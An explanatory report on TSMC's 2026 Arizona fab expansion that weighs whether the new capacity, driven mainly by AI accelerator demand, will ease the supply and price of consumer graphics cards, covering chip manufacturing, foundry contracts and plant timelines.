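# TSMC's 2026 expansion for AI chips and the price of consumer graphics cards

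## How a graphics card is made and who supplies its parts

A graphics card computes the images on a personal computer's screen. It carries a graphics chip, or GPU (graphics processing unit), and its own memory. Two American companies, Nvidia and AMD, design nearly all the chips on these cards, but neither owns a factory that could make them. Both rely on TSMC (Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company), the largest foundry, or maker of chips that other companies design. TSMC also makes the far bigger chips that train and run AI models, and in July 2026 it pledged another $100 billion for plants in Arizona. Whether that money helps graphics card buyers depends on where the supply chains for graphics cards and AI chips overlap.

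Two of Nvidia's consumer cards, the GeForce RTX 5080 and the cheaper RTX 5070 Ti, use the same chip.

### From design to working die

Nvidia's engineers produce files that describe a chip's billions of transistors, layer by layer. TSMC uses the files to make photomasks, the plates that hold the pattern for each layer. A TSMC fab (chip factory) then prints the patterns onto wafers, silicon discs 300 mm across. Machines coat each wafer, expose it to light, etch it and deposit new material, repeating these steps for three months or more. All the chips on a wafer go through these steps together, so a wafer costs roughly the same to process whether it holds a few large chips or hundreds of small ones. Foundries therefore measure and sell their capacity in wafers.

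At the end, probes test each chip on the wafer, and a saw cuts the wafer into dies, each the silicon for one chip. The die in the RTX 5080 and 5070 Ti, which Nvidia calls GB203, measures 378 mm², a little under 2 cm on a side, and holds 45.6 billion transistors, according to Nvidia's white paper on the RTX Blackwell design.

A speck of dust or a flaw in one layer can ruin a circuit, so some dies always fail. The share that work is called the yield, and it is lower for large dies because each is more likely to contain a defect. The simplest model puts the yield at e^(−A×D), where A is the die's area and D is the average number of fatal defects per unit of area. Foundries keep their actual defect rates secret, but at an assumed rate of one fatal defect per 10 cm² of wafer, about 77% of the 263 mm² dies in Nvidia's RTX 5070 would work, compared with 69% of the GB203 dies and 47% of the 750 mm²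 dies in the RTX 5090, the largest card in the range.

Nvidia can sell many of the flawed dies. GB203 consists largely of 84 copies of the same processing block. The RTX 5080 uses all 84 and the RTX 5070 Ti uses 70, so a die with a defect in one block can still go into the cheaper card with that block switched off. Nvidia can also switch off good blocks if the cheaper card sells better, so the split between the two cards is partly a commercial decision. The RTX 5090 uses 170 of the 192 blocks on its die, so even Nvidia's top consumer card can use a flawed die.

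Manufacturing processes are named by node, such as 4nm or 3nm. The numbers once referred to a physical dimension on the chip, but now a smaller number marks a newer process that fits more transistors into the same area. A chip is designed for one node at one foundry. Moving the design elsewhere means redoing much of the layout, making new masks and testing everything again, so companies usually change node or foundry when they launch a new generation. According to Nvidia's white paper, Samsung made the RTX 3080's chip on its 8nm process, while TSMC makes the chips for its successors, the RTX 4080 and 5080, on its 4nm process. Unlike the RTX 3080, the RTX 5080 therefore uses TSMC wafers that could go to other chips.

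### From die to shop

A bare die is fragile, and its contacts are too fine to solder to an ordinary circuit board. Packaging solves both problems, and for a graphics chip it is routine. A contractor mounts the die on a substrate, a small multilayer base that spreads the contacts far enough apart to solder. The chip is then tested again.

The packaged chip then goes to a board partner such as Asus, MSI or Gigabyte. In its quarterly filing for the period to 26 July, Nvidia (2026) lists these companies as direct customers, under the term "AIBs" (add-in-board makers). The board partner supplies the circuit board, power circuitry and cooler, and solders on the memory. The cooler has to remove up to 360 watts of heat on an RTX 5080 and 300 watts on a 5070 Ti.

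That memory is GDDR, a fast kind of DRAM (the ordinary working memory of computers) that sits in separate chips around the GPU. GB203 has eight memory controllers, and both cards carry 16 GB of the current version, GDDR7, which works out to one 2 GB chip per controller. TSMC makes none of this memory. Nvidia's *2026 Annual Report* (2026) names SK Hynix, Micron and Samsung as its memory suppliers, and all three run their own memory fabs.

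Board partners sell finished cards to distributors, which sell them to shops. Nvidia suggests a retail price at launch, but apart from a small number of cards under its own brand, it sells the chip, and these companies decide what to charge for the card.

### Which nodes the current chips use

All four RTX 50 cards in Nvidia's white paper use 4N, a version of TSMC's 4nm process customized for Nvidia. AMD (2025) presented the chip in its Radeon 9000 series as a single 356.5 mm² die, also made on TSMC's 4nm process, and AMD's reference guide lists 4nm for both the RX 9070 XT and the RX 9070. TechInsights' *AMD Navi 48 (RDNA 4) Digital Floorplan Analysis* (2025), an outside analysis, also identifies the RX 9070 XT's die as made on TSMC's 4nm process, using 300 mm wafers.

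AI accelerators, the data-center chips that train and run AI models, are moving to a new manufacturing node. Nvidia's main accelerators of the past two years are called Blackwell, like the RTX 50 cards, but Nvidia says they use a different custom TSMC process, 4NP. That process and the cards' 4N both belong to TSMC's 4nm family, a refinement of its 5nm node. Market researchers usually count 5nm and 4nm capacity together.

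Its successor, Rubin, uses a newer node. Nvidia does not name it in its technical description of the chip, but Digital Citizen's *NVIDIA Rubin GPU Packs 336 Billion Transistors* and Notebookcheck both identify it as N3P, a version of TSMC's 3nm process. HWCooling's *Nvidia unveils its most powerful GPU yet* also lists the chip as 3nm.

| Product | Silicon | TSMC process | Memory | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
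| RTX 5090 | one die, 750 mm² | 4N (4nm) | 32 GB GDDR7 | Nvidia |
| RTX 5080 and 5070 Ti | one die, 378 mm² | 4N (4nm) | 16 GB GDDR7 | Nvidia |
| RTX 5070 | one die, 263 mm² | 4N (4nm) | 12 GB GDDR7 | Nvidia |
| RX 9070 XT | one die, 356.5 mm² | 4nm | 16 GB GDDR6 | AMD, AMD |
| Blackwell accelerator | two dies of maximum size | 4NP (4nm) | HBM3E | Nvidia, Notebookcheck |
| Rubin accelerator | two dies, around 800 mm² each | N3P (3nm) | up to 288 GB HBM4 | Nvidia, HWCooling, Digital Citizen |

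Accelerators have only begun to move from the 4nm lines to 3nm. Rubin brought in $20 billion in its first quarter of sales (Shilov, 2026, *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion*). Nvidia's whole data-center business brought in $107.6 billion that quarter (secwatch.observer, 2026, *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY*), so more than four-fifths of data-center revenue still came from other products. Much of that was presumably from Blackwell, which made up the majority of Nvidia's system shipments in the previous quarter. Nvidia plans to keep shipping both Blackwell and Rubin.

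### How an AI accelerator differs from a graphics chip

The most obvious difference between an AI accelerator and a consumer graphics chip is size. The machines that print chips can expose an area of at most 26 by 33 mm at once, known as the reticle limit. Nvidia builds each Blackwell or Rubin accelerator from two dies of about that size, linked so closely that software treats them as one GPU. A Rubin has roughly four times the silicon area of the chip in an RTX 5080 and more than seven times as many transistors, with 336 billion.

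Rubin also uses a different kind of memory, called HBM (high-bandwidth memory), which is DRAM stacked in layers with vertical wires running through them. Its stacks are 12 layers high and hold up to 288 GB in total. They transfer up to 22 terabytes of data per second, compared with 960 gigabytes per second for the memory on an RTX 5080. AI models need that speed because the chip has to read a large part of the model from memory for each piece of text it produces.

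An ordinary substrate can't carry wiring this dense, so the GPU dies and HBM stacks sit side by side on an intermediate layer with thousands of very fine connections. This is called advanced packaging, and TSMC's main form of it is CoWoS (chip on wafer on substrate). Notebookcheck describes the Rubin package as about four times the reticle limit in area, up from 3.3 times for Blackwell. CoWoS has separate production lines, which have their own capacity shortage. *AI Compute Boom Propels Foundry 2.0 Market to USD 360 billion* (Zeng, March 2026) put TSMC's capacity target at 125,000 wafers a month and reported that work exceeding TSMC's capacity was going to ASE, a Taiwanese packaging company.

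RTX 50 and RX 9000 cards use neither CoWoS packaging nor HBM. A CoWoS shortage therefore delays accelerators but does not directly affect the supply of graphics cards, and new packaging plants would not directly increase it.

Graphics cards and AI accelerators both use TSMC's 4nm wafers, at least while Blackwell accelerators stay in production. TrendForce's *Global Foundry Revenue Approaches US$53.49 Billion in 2Q26* (2026) attributes the full order books on TSMC's 5/4nm and 3nm lines that quarter to AI server GPUs and XPUs (a loose term for other AI accelerators, often cloud companies' own designs). Graphics cards were competing for space on the 5/4nm line.

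Memory links graphics cards and AI chips less directly. GDDR and HBM are not interchangeable, but the same three companies make both from DRAM wafers and can shift some production toward whichever is more profitable.

### How chip designers buy foundry capacity

Nvidia and AMD have few alternatives to TSMC for manufacturing their chips. TrendForce put TSMC's share of foundry revenue at 72.5% in the second quarter of 2026, on sales of nearly $40.2 billion. Counterpoint Research's *Global Pure-Foundry Market Share* gives a figure of 73% for the same quarter.

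Zeng's 2026 forecast of 44% is for a wider market. IDC, the research firm Zeng works for, uses a category called "Foundry 2.0", which also includes packaging and testing companies, photomask makers, and companies that manufacture their own non-memory chips, such as Intel. IDC expects this market to exceed $360 billion in 2026. Four quarters at TSMC's second-quarter rate would come to about $161 billion, or 45% of that, which is consistent with Zeng's forecast. The narrower definition is more useful for graphics cards, but even it probably understates how much the designer of a 4nm chip depends on TSMC, because it includes revenue from old nodes, where TSMC has many competitors.

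Samsung is the main alternative to TSMC. Nvidia's annual report lists it as a second source of wafers, and Zeng includes an Nvidia AI chip, the Groq 3 LPU, among Samsung's orders. Moving the RTX 50 designs to Samsung would require reworking them, as any change of foundry does.

Chip designers give the foundry a forecast of how many wafers they will want on each node, often a year or more ahead, and update it regularly. The foundry plans its production lines around these forecasts, and the designers place firm orders later. Processing the wafers takes months, and the chips must then be packaged and tested. Even when the foundry has room, it takes most of six months for a decision to make more graphics chips to increase the supply in shops.

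When capacity is short, large customers sign commitments to secure it, because forecasts alone are not enough. Fortune (2026) reported that Nvidia's supply-related commitments rose from $50.3 billion to $95.2 billion in the three months to January 2026. Nvidia's own filing lists $119 billion in the spring and $279 billion on 26 July, to cover demand "for the next several years". In the November results they reached $390 billion, nearly eight times the level of a year earlier. Not all of this is for TSMC wafers, since Nvidia also has to secure memory, packaging and the assembly of whole systems.

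Some customers also pay in advance. *Nvidia 10-Q for period ended October 26, 2025*, a summary of an earlier filing, lists $3.5 billion in prepaid supply and capacity agreements. That was about 7% of Nvidia's commitments at the time, so suppliers mostly get promises to buy.

Purchase commitments can be expensive to break. In April 2025 the US government began to require a license for exports of the H20, an accelerator Nvidia sold in China. Demand fell, and Nvidia took a $4.5 billion charge for inventory and purchase obligations it no longer needed. A company will only make commitments this large if it is confident of its sales years ahead, and at the moment that confidence comes from data center demand.

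TSMC's fabs already run around the clock, so increasing output mostly requires more machines and eventually a new building. The building needs a cleanroom with filtered air, foundations that keep out vibration, and large supplies of power and very pure water. Only the Dutch company ASML makes the extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines that print the finest layers at these nodes, and buyers wait a long time for them. After installing and adjusting the equipment, engineers run test wafers until the yield approaches that of TSMC's existing fabs, and customers check that their designs work on the new lines.

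Most of these steps have to happen in order, so the process takes years. A leading-edge fab also costs tens of billions of dollars and loses money quickly when half its capacity is unused, so TSMC wants good evidence that demand will last before it starts to build. Multi-year commitments like Nvidia's are part of that evidence.

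## The July 2026 announcement and the argument that consumers would not benefit

On TSMC's quarterly call with analysts on 16 July 2026, C.C. Wei, its chairman and chief executive, announced another $100 billion of construction in Arizona. TSMC said demand was strong enough to justify the expansion. According to the transcript, *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), the money will pay for several fabs at the 2nm node and below, and for advanced packaging plants.

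### What TSMC announced

The pledge brings TSMC's planned spending in Arizona to $265 billion. The company first committed $65 billion. It raised this to $165 billion in March 2025, adding three fabs, two packaging plants and a research center (Deng, 2026, *TSMC pledges extra US$100b for Arizona fab expansion*).

It's less clear what the new money will build. Wei said "probably" four or more fabs, then told an analyst that the number included packaging plants. The Commerce Department's release, which its standards agency NIST (2026) also posted, lists four new facilities and 12 in total, again counting fabs and packaging plants together. But MacRumors' *Apple's Chipmaker Pledges $100 Billion More for US Plants* (2026) cites an official who told Bloomberg that the final mix could be 10 fabs and two packaging plants. TSMC's earlier plans already included six fabs and two packaging plants, so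 all four new plants would be fabs, which is hard to reconcile with Wei's answer. The mix matters for graphics cards because they need wafers but not advanced packaging.

Tom's Hardware's *TSMC commits another $100 billion to Arizona* (2026) estimates that a 2nm fab producing about 20,000 wafers a month costs $25 billion to $35 billion to build and equip. At that price, $100 billion would buy three or four fabs, which would produce at most 80,000 wafers a month. Any money spent on packaging would lower that output.

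TSMC has set no dates. When two analysts asked for a timetable, Wei said the company would move as fast as it could, but the pace would depend on the market and customers' demand. The Commerce Department presents the pledge as a result of a January 2026 trade deal, under which Taiwanese companies are to invest $250 billion in the United States. In return, Washington cut tariffs on Taiwanese goods to 15%. Tom's Hardware points out that a pledge tied to demand satisfies the deal without committing TSMC to a schedule.

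Trade policy therefore helps explain why these plants will be in Arizona. For someone buying a graphics card, the location matters much less than TSMC's total output, only part of which will come from Arizona. Wei also described 13 fabs and packaging plants that TSMC is building in Taiwan over the next several years, and three additional 3nm fabs, one each in Taiwan, Arizona and Japan.

On the same call, TSMC raised its 2026 capital spending budget for all its sites from $52–56 billion to $60–64 billion. Between 70% and 80% of the budget will go to advanced manufacturing processes, and 10% to 20% to packaging, testing, mask making and other items. Wei attributed the increase to rising demand and higher machine prices, so not all of it will buy extra capacity. The quarter's results gave TSMC plenty of money to spend, with revenue of $40.2 billion, a gross margin of 67.7% and net income of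 about $22 billion, up 77% on a year earlier (TSMC, 2026).

### What the coverage said about graphics cards

Most reports attributed the pledge to demand for AI. In *Taiwan’s chip superpower just pledged another $100 billion*, an Associated Press story carried by Fortune, Chan (2026) called TSMC a key supplier to Nvidia and Apple and linked its new plants to AI and data centers. Deng wrote that TSMC was rushing to meet an AI-driven boom. TrendForce's *TSMC’s $265B U.S. Bet* (2026) discussed the plan alongside Intel's reported move to bring more of its production back in-house.

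Two websites for PC enthusiasts, whose readers buy graphics cards, also concentrated on accelerators. Tom's Hardware argued that the packaging plants may matter more than the fabs, because CoWoS packaging limits accelerator production more than wafer supply does. TechSpot's *TSMC plans include at least four more 2nm fabs* (2026) also names packaging as one of the biggest constraints on accelerators. Neither article mentions the supply or price of graphics cards, nor does Chan's.

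The complaint on behalf of gamers predates the July announcement. PC Gamer's *The world's biggest chip maker TSMC says it still can't keep up*, a report on TSMC's 2025 shareholder meeting, quoted Wei as saying that AI demand was consistently ahead of supply, and concluded in its subheading that gaming GPUs were "still going to be hard to come by". In PC Gamer's *TSMC boss claims the chipmaker doesn't need to pick winners*, the writer hoped that some of TSMC's AI revenue would trickle down to gamers as "derivative gaming chips and GPUs". Both remarks were made in passing, but readers could easily apply the argument behind them to the July news.

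### The argument in four premises

Written out in full, the argument runs:

1. TSMC is building the new capacity for AI customers.
2. Capacity will stay scarce even so, and TSMC's customers will use it for their most valuable orders.
3. Graphics cards need that same capacity.
4. Scarcity and higher wafer costs reach the price of a card in the shop.

Therefore the expansion brings graphics card buyers no relief.

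None of the articles above contains the whole argument, but other reporting supports parts of it. The scarcity in premise 2 comes from Wei, who said in June 2026 that demand had outstripped what TSMC could supply (Wang, 2026, *TSMC says AI demand affecting supply*). *TSMC CEO C.C. Wei says, ‘It will be a long time’* (Morales, 2026) quotes him telling shareholders that catching up would take a long time. On the July call, an analyst said he and others assumed demand for 3nm and newer chips was 30% to 50% above supply. Wei declined to give a number but called the gap "very big".

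The rest of premise 2, about the most valuable orders, is an inference. Wei said only that TSMC works with customers to divide wafers in the right ratio among CPUs (general-purpose processors), GPUs and other AI accelerators. He was answering a question about AI chips, and graphics cards did not come up.

Premise 3 is only loosely true of today's cards. PC Gamer's *TSMC reportedly plots 2027 start date for its 3 nm US fab* (2025) noted that TSMC's first Arizona fab runs N4, which is in the same 4nm family as the processes used for today's graphics chips. The money announced in July is for 2nm and below, and no current card uses a 2nm chip. Today's cards could still benefit indirectly if AI chips moved to the new fabs and freed space on the 4nm lines. But TSMC is already converting some of its 5nm equipment in Taiwan to make 3nm chips, so card designers can't count on getting all the space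 AI chips free up.

Reports of higher wafer prices give premise 4 some support. Uko (2026), in *TSMC is reportedly hiking prices for 'all advanced nodes'*, put the increase at 5% to 10% and listed Nvidia and AMD among the customers who would pay it. TechSpot's *TSMC plans up to 10% price increases on advanced and mature nodes*, citing Nikkei Asia, gave a start date of 2027. According to Morales, however, Wei had told shareholders in June that he would keep prices stable. Higher wafer prices would also establish only part of premise 4, since a wafer is one of several costs in a finished card.

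The argument depends heavily on premise 2. Even if every new wafer went to an AI customer, card buyers could still benefit, because AI customers with enough wafers would stop competing for the ones graphics chips use. Card buyers would not benefit if AI customers were so short of wafers that they absorbed the new ones and still wanted more. If demand is 30% above supply, TSMC has to raise output by 30% just to fill today's orders, and AI orders are still growing.

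"No relief" can also mean either that cards won't get cheaper or that the expansion won't affect their price. The four premises support the first claim much better than the second. Without new fabs, AI customers would be competing for even fewer wafers, and cards might become scarcer than they are now. Even if prices rise, card buyers could still be better off than if TSMC had built nothing.

### Is the new capacity for AI customers?

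Wei's account of how TSMC plans its capacity is the best evidence for premise 1. TSMC asks its customers how many chips they will need, then asks those customers' own customers, who are mainly cloud companies. It discounts the answers because ambitious chief executives tend to overestimate, and their forecasts add up to more than the market can take. It also checks on data centers under construction, down to the buildings and server racks, to make sure its chips won't end up in storage. These are all checks on AI demand, and Wei described nothing comparable for personal computers or graphics cards.

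He said that rising component prices and an uncertain economy were hurting the "consumer and the price-sensitive end-market segment", and that TSMC was therefore planning cautiously. MarketBeat's *Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Q1 Earnings Call Highlights* (2026) records a similar warning from him three months earlier. TSMC is unlikely to be spending $100 billion to serve a market it views this way.

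An analyst asked Wei whether the higher spending and sales forecasts came from AI in the cloud, from "edge" AI, which runs on devices such as phones and PCs, or from more expensive equipment. Wei replied, "It's all AI related, everything." His answer didn't distinguish data centers from devices, and a few minutes later he said equipment prices were also a reason for the higher spending.

TSMC's revenue for the second quarter of 2026 shows the same shift toward AI, though TSMC divides it into broad categories. The dollar amounts below are calculated from TSMC's percentages.

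| Category | Share of revenue | Approximate revenue | Change from previous quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-performance computing (HPC) | 66% | $26.5 billion | +20% |
| Smartphones | 22% | $8.8 billion | −4% |
| Internet of things (connected devices) | 5% | $2.0 billion | +4% |
| Automotive | 4% | $1.6 billion | +15% |
| Digital consumer electronics | 1% | $0.4 billion | +5% |

HPC brought in three times as much revenue as smartphones. Its share of the total rose by about four percentage points in one quarter, while the smartphone share fell by about the same amount.

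The 66% in the table is for HPC, a category that includes AI accelerators, GPUs and data-center CPUs (longyield, 2026, *TSMC the AI foundry prints again*). Gaming graphics chips are therefore counted with the accelerators, not under consumer electronics. The table doesn't show how much of the $26.5 billion came from graphics cards, or whether that part grew or shrank. Accelerators almost certainly account for most of the growth, but the evidence for that comes from Wei's description of demand and Nvidia's own sales rather than the table.

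### Where Apple and Nvidia fit

Wei said the Arizona plants would support "strong multi-year demand from our leading US customers", but didn't name them. According to MacRumors, they reportedly include Apple, Nvidia and Broadcom. Broadcom fits premise 1 fairly well because it designs AI accelerators for cloud companies, among other chips. It is less clear whether Apple and Nvidia fit.

Apple makes most of its money from phones, computers and other consumer devices. When TSMC broke ground on its third Arizona fab in 2025, Apple's chief executive, Tim Cook, called Apple "TSMC Arizona's first and largest customer". The first Arizona fab has already made some of Apple's A16 chips, which go into iPhones. If Apple also takes a large part of the new capacity, much of the $100 billion will serve consumers, and premise 1 is wrong as it stands.

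Cook's claim is limited evidence, however, because he was describing the site in 2025, and the first fab now makes other major products. *Nvidia and Intel tout homegrown American chip supply chain prowess* (James, 2026) reports that the fab makes dies for Nvidia's Blackwell accelerators, though the dies still go to Taiwan for packaging. Apple's future needs are also uncertain. MacRumors reports that Apple has been looking at Intel and Samsung as backup suppliers, and that the timing of the new plants could depend partly on how much American capacity Apple wants.

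Even a large Apple order would do nothing directly for graphics cards, because a wafer used for iPhone chips is as unavailable to GeForce buyers as one used for AI accelerators. Apple's rank in Arizona also doesn't show who gains from the expansion overall. If Apple moved some of its 2nm production from Taiwan to Arizona, the Taiwanese lines would have room for another customer, possibly an AI company. "AI demand rather than consumers" is a poor description of the plan because it treats all electronics buyers as one group, when phone buyers may well get chips from these fabs while graphics card buyers get none.

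The first Arizona fab's reported products fit this reading. They include phone chips for Apple, accelerator dies for Nvidia and, according to PC Gamer, CPU dies for AMD, but no consumer graphics chips, even though the fab makes 4nm chips.

A different difficulty is that Nvidia designs both AI accelerators and graphics cards. So does AMD, and *TSMC's Arizona Chip Investment Swells To $265 Billion Amid Blowout Profits* (Lilly, 2026) lists both companies among TSMC's major customers. The same companies therefore compete for wafers for AI chips and order them for graphics cards. Nvidia could in principle use the capacity TSMC reserves for it to make either product, as long as it has a design for that node, and the choice is largely its own. Its finances suggest that it favors accelerators. In the quarterly results it published in November 2026, data centers accounted for about 93% of revenue,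 which left about 7% for graphics cards and everything else.

A 2nm line can make phone chips, CPUs and graphics chips as well as AI accelerators, so the fabs are not tied to AI. TSMC (2026) reports that it made 12,682 products for 534 customers in 2025. Wei expects very strong demand until 2029 or 2030 but said he wasn't sure whether it would dip before then. If AI orders fell short after TSMC had built the fabs, it would have a strong incentive to offer the spare capacity to customers for other products.

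Premise 1 is easier to defend if it is narrowed to the claim that TSMC is expanding mainly because it expects AI demand to last, and that neither TSMC nor any customer has set aside part of the new capacity for graphics cards. This version allows for some of the capacity going to chips for Apple's phones, and it is enough to support the rest of the argument. It also describes TSMC's forecast in July 2026, which could change before the new fabs produce their first wafer.

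## When the new plants could make graphics chips

The plants TSMC added to its Arizona plans in July 2026 are unlikely to make any chips before 2030, and they are not meant for the process used to make the chips in today's graphics cards. News reports often obscure this by using "capacity" to mean the money a company has pledged, a plant it has built, or the wafers the plant produces. Only the wafers can be made into graphics chips, and they arrive years after the pledge.

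### From a pledge to a wafer

TSMC finished the building for its second Arizona fab in 2025, according to GeekRadar's *TSMC breaks ground on its fifth Arizona fab* (2026). In July 2026, finance chief Wendell Huang said the company would soon start installing equipment there, TrendForce reported. By October, installation was under way and TSMC expected volume production in the third quarter of 2027, according to 张's *台积电法说会*, a Chinese account of that month's call with analysts. Volume production would then begin about two years after the building was finished.

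That schedule is already accelerated. TSMC had planned to start production at its second Arizona fab in 2028 but moved the date forward in January 2026 under pressure from American customers, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's Fab 2 in Arizona to begin mass production* (2026). The building was already complete, and strong demand brought the date forward by some months, perhaps a year.

The later fabs are much further from production. Work on the third began in spring 2025, according to Evertiq's *TSMC breaks ground on third Arizona fab* (2025). Phoenix Business Journal's *TSMC breaks ground on advanced packaging facility in north Phoenix* (2026) reports that early construction of the fourth fab and the first packaging plant had begun by April 2026. TrendForce's *TSMC’s 2nd Arizona Fab Reportedly to Install 3nm Gear in 3Q26* (2025) lists 2nm and A16, TSMC's next process after 2nm, for the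 third and fourth fabs. Electronics360's *TSMC to build 5 more Arizona fabs* (2026) gives 2030 as the production target for the third to sixth fabs. TSMC plans to open the packaging plant by 2029, according to Brown's *TSMC Unveils New A13 Process Node and CoWoS Roadmap* (2026).

| Arizona plant | Process | Building | Equipment | Volume production | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First fab | 4nm | finished | installed | since late 2024 | GeekRadar |
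| Second fab | 3nm | finished in 2025 | going in, October 2026 | third quarter of 2027 | GeekRadar, 张 |
| Third fab | 2nm, A16 | begun spring 2025 | no date | by the end of the decade | Evertiq, GeekRadar |
| Fourth fab | 2nm, A16 | early work by April 2026 | no date | 2030 (reported target) | Phoenix Business Journal, TrendForce, Electronics360 |
| Fifth fab | not specified | begun 4 December 2026 | no date | 2030 (reported in January); no date from TSMC in December | GeekRadar, Electronics360 |
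| Sixth fab | not specified | planned | no date | 2030 (reported target) | Electronics360 |
| First packaging plant | packaging only | early work by April 2026 | no date | by 2029 | Phoenix Business Journal, Brown |
| Plants added in July 2026 | 2nm and below, plus packaging | announced | no date | no date | TSMC |

TSMC has given no dates for the July additions, and on its Arizona web page it says only that it intends to build them. The fifth fab appears to be part of the six-fab plan TSMC had before July, but its groundbreaking caused some confusion about whether the investment was new. President Trump put TSMC's Arizona investment at $365 billion, and *TSMC to invest $100B more in US chip infrastructure* (Deutscher, 2026) treated the event as a new $100 billion commitment. TSMC then told Reuters that the total was still $265 billion.

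The schedules of TSMC's other fabs give a rough estimate of when the July plants could start production. If TSMC broke ground on one of them early in 2027 and finished the building in two years, the pace it was reportedly aiming for in Arizona, it could start installing equipment early in 2029. The second fab will take about a year to go from the start of installation to volume production, so on the same schedule the new fab would reach volume production early in 2030. Any wait for machines would push that date back, and the second fab's building stood finished for at least half a year before installation began.

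Wei told analysts in July that it takes more than five years to develop a process and a product, prepare the capacity and reach high volume. TSMC has already developed its 2nm process, so another 2nm fab should take less time. A fab for A14, the generation after 2nm, depends on a process that TSMC doesn't expect to have in volume production anywhere until 2028.

### Which graphics cards could use a 2nm fab

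The July plants could only make chips for a later generation of cards that Nvidia or AMD designs for 2nm or below, not for the RTX 50 or RX 9000 series.

Nvidia released its last three generations of consumer cards in 2020, 2022 and early 2025. If it keeps to that pace, the successor to the RTX 50 series will arrive in 2027 and the generation after that in 2029 or 2030. That later generation is the earliest that could contain chips from the July plants, and only if Nvidia chooses a 2nm or smaller process and TSMC finishes a fab about as fast as it ever has in Arizona. If either happens a year late, the earliest cards that could use those chips would be the ones released in 2031 or 2032. These dates are projections from past release intervals.

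Nvidia has also been slow to put consumer cards on TSMC's newest process. TSMC began volume production at 3nm at the end of 2022, but the RTX 50 cards, launched two years later, stayed on 4nm. AMD's published plans for 2nm chips from Arizona are for server processors, according to GeekRadar, and AMD has mentioned only high-performance computing in its plans for A14 there.

If a graphics card does use 2nm, its chips may well come from Taiwan. TSMC began 2nm volume production in late 2025 and expects to double its annual output in 2027, according to 郑 (2026), *台积电季度净利润创新高，AI需求旺盛、加速全球扩产*. City of Phoenix's *TSMC Announces Additional $100 Billion Investment In Arizona* estimates that Arizona will have only about 30% of TSMC's capacity at 2nm and below, even after all the announced fabs are complete.

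For cards launched before 2030, 3nm fabs matter more. Rubin accelerators already use 3nm, and it would be a natural next step for graphics chips. SemiWiki quotes Wei giving dates in April for three new 3nm fabs: Tainan in Taiwan in the first half of 2027, Arizona in the second half, and Japan in 2028. In October TSMC added another in Tainan for the first half of 2028. None of these is part of the July pledge. They could help card buyers by making chips for a 3nm card or by taking over AI work that now occupies 4nm lines.

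TSMC is not reserving its 4nm lines for graphics cards in the meantime. It plans to upgrade older fabs to 5nm or 4nm as well as converting some 4nm lines to 3nm, according to Rißka in *TSMC, Samsung und Intel*, so it will gain some 5nm and 4nm lines while losing others. Together, 5nm and 4nm brought in 33% of TSMC's wafer revenue in the second quarter of 2026 and 28% in the third. TSMC's total revenue grew by 16% between those quarters, so 5nm and 4nm revenue fell by only about 1% in dollars, while 3nm revenue rose by more than a quarter. Unless prices moved sharply, TSMC made about as many 5nm and 4nm wafers in the third quarter as in the second.

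The July pledge cannot add any wafers in 2026 or 2027, but it could still have a small effect on prices in those years through expectations or costs. A chip designer that expects more supply in 2030 has slightly less reason to commit to wafers years ahead, and TSMC may try to pass the higher cost of American plants on to its customers. Either effect would be hard to detect in the price of a card. Expensive cards in late 2026 are not evidence that the expansion has failed, since it hasn't yet had time to increase supply.

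### The shortage of chipmaking machines

More money would not necessarily bring the dates forward, because TSMC also needs machines. In July Huang said he foresaw no bottlenecks in the expansion, since TSMC works with its toolmakers well in advance. By September, DIGITIMES's *Weekly news roundup* (2026) listed equipment shortages among the problems that could slow new capacity. In October TSMC itself described equipment supply as tight, according to *TSMC "반도체 수요 둔화 징후 전혀 없다"* (박, 2026), a Korean report on the analysts' call.

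Wei was blunter at the groundbreaking on 4 December. After AMD's chief executive, Lisa Su, used her speech to ask for more wafers, Wei told the customers present that he had none left to give, as 何 (2026) reported in *科技巨頭爭搶晶圓產能 魏哲家直言「台積電一片都不剩」*. He then singled out executives of three toolmakers in the audience, ASML, Applied Materials and Lam Research, and blamed the wafer shortage on a shortage of their machines, according to Shilov (2026), in *'Remember his face'*. Applied Materials and Lam Research make much of the equipment that deposits and etches a chip's layers. A production line needs both this equipment and ASML's lithography machines, so a late delivery from one supplier can leave the others' machines idle.

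Wei was joking, and it suited him to send impatient customers to someone else. TSMC also set its own spending plans, and did so before demand reached its present level. But the October statement, made in an ordinary discussion of results, supports the same conclusion. Huang's July remark is also compatible with Wei's December one, because TSMC may have secured the machines for its existing plan but be unable to get enough to go beyond it. TSMC's capital spending fell from $15.7 billion in the second quarter to $13.8 billion in the third, while its full-year budget stayed the same. Late deliveries could cause such a drop, although capital spending is always uneven from quarter to quarter.

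Toolmakers have to enlarge their own factories before they can ship many more machines. On TSMC's July call, an analyst said ASML had just announced that it would expand its extreme-ultraviolet capacity for 2028. If a machine delivered that year takes as long to bring into production as those at the second Arizona fab, it would start producing wafers in 2029.

Until then, TSMC has to divide the available machines among 13 plants in Taiwan and five or six abroad. Installing more machines in Phoenix leaves fewer for Tainan, so hurrying the Arizona plants could move production there from Taiwan without increasing the total.

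### Samsung, Intel and older processes

Graphics chips don't have to come from TSMC. Samsung made Nvidia's as recently as the RTX 30 series. According to a SemiWiki article, Samsung has fixed its yield problems at 5nm and 4nm, which would make it a plausible supplier for chips like those in current cards. But SemiWiki also argues in the article that moving a TSMC 5nm design to TSMC's 3nm process is easier than moving it to Samsung's 4nm, so a company that has to redo its chip anyway would have reason to stay with TSMC and get a better process.

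Samsung also has limited spare capacity. According to Rißka, most of its fabs make memory, and its new fab in Texas won't ship its first chips until 2027. Rißka concludes that neither Samsung nor Intel can make up TSMC's shortfall. Nvidia's Groq 3 order with Samsung does not add to the supply of graphics cards.

Intel reportedly plans to make 80–90% of the main processor dies for Nova Lake, an upcoming PC processor, on its own 18A process instead of TSMC's 2nm. That would free 2nm wafers at TSMC, and Taiwan's Commercial Times, cited by TrendForce, expects this to help AMD make server processors and AI accelerators. Graphics card buyers would benefit little, since none of today's cards uses 2nm.

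TSMC is also discussing using production space at Terafab, Elon Musk's planned chip plant. Wei said TSMC would have to operate any such fab, and the two sides were still negotiating in October.

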